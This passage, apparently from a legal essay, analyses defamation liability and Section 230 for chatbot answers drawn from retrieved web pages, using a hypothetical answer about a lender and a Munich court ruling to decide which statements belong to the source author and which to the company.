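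If the model is just as likely to make the accusation after the expert removes every retrieved page, the accusation came from the model's weights or the user's question, not from the linked pages. The company would then have to search its training data again for someone who made the accusation earlier.

Even if removing a page changes the answer a lot, that alone does not make the page's author the source of the accusation. In the Munich case, removing the law firm's article might have made the claim disappear, although the article did not mention the publishers. The company therefore has to show both that the page contains the accusation and that the answer depended on it. The expert can strengthen the second point by changing the lender's name in the blog post. If the chatbot then accuses the substitute, it took the accusation from the page.

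### Whose information is in the answer?

Suppose a user asks whether the lender committed forgery, and the chatbot replies: "Yes. A blogger wrote in 2019 that the lender forged loan papers. The attorney general later sued the company. Borrowers should stop paying." It links to the blog post and to a news report about a lawsuit against a different lender.

If the blogger wrote what the chatbot attributes to him, the second sentence can fairly be called his information. The chatbot reworded the accusation, but he made it, and the lender can sue him for it. This is as close as a generated answer comes to a search snippet. It is still open to argument whether Section 230 covers the sentence, because a court that followed the Munich court's first reason would treat the rewording itself as the company's statement.

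The third sentence is the company's, because the system took the journalist's information about another lender and attached it to this one. The link to the article makes the error easier to prove, because the lender's lawyer can compare the article with the answer.

The "Yes" is also the company's own statement, because the chatbot used it to confirm the blogger's accusation. The Munich court treated the same word as the first sign that Google had gone beyond showing search results. An American court could reasonably do the same, since the "Yes" adds the chatbot's credibility to the accusation. The advice to stop paying came from neither page, so the company could not attribute it to either author, though advice is less likely than an accusation to be defamatory.
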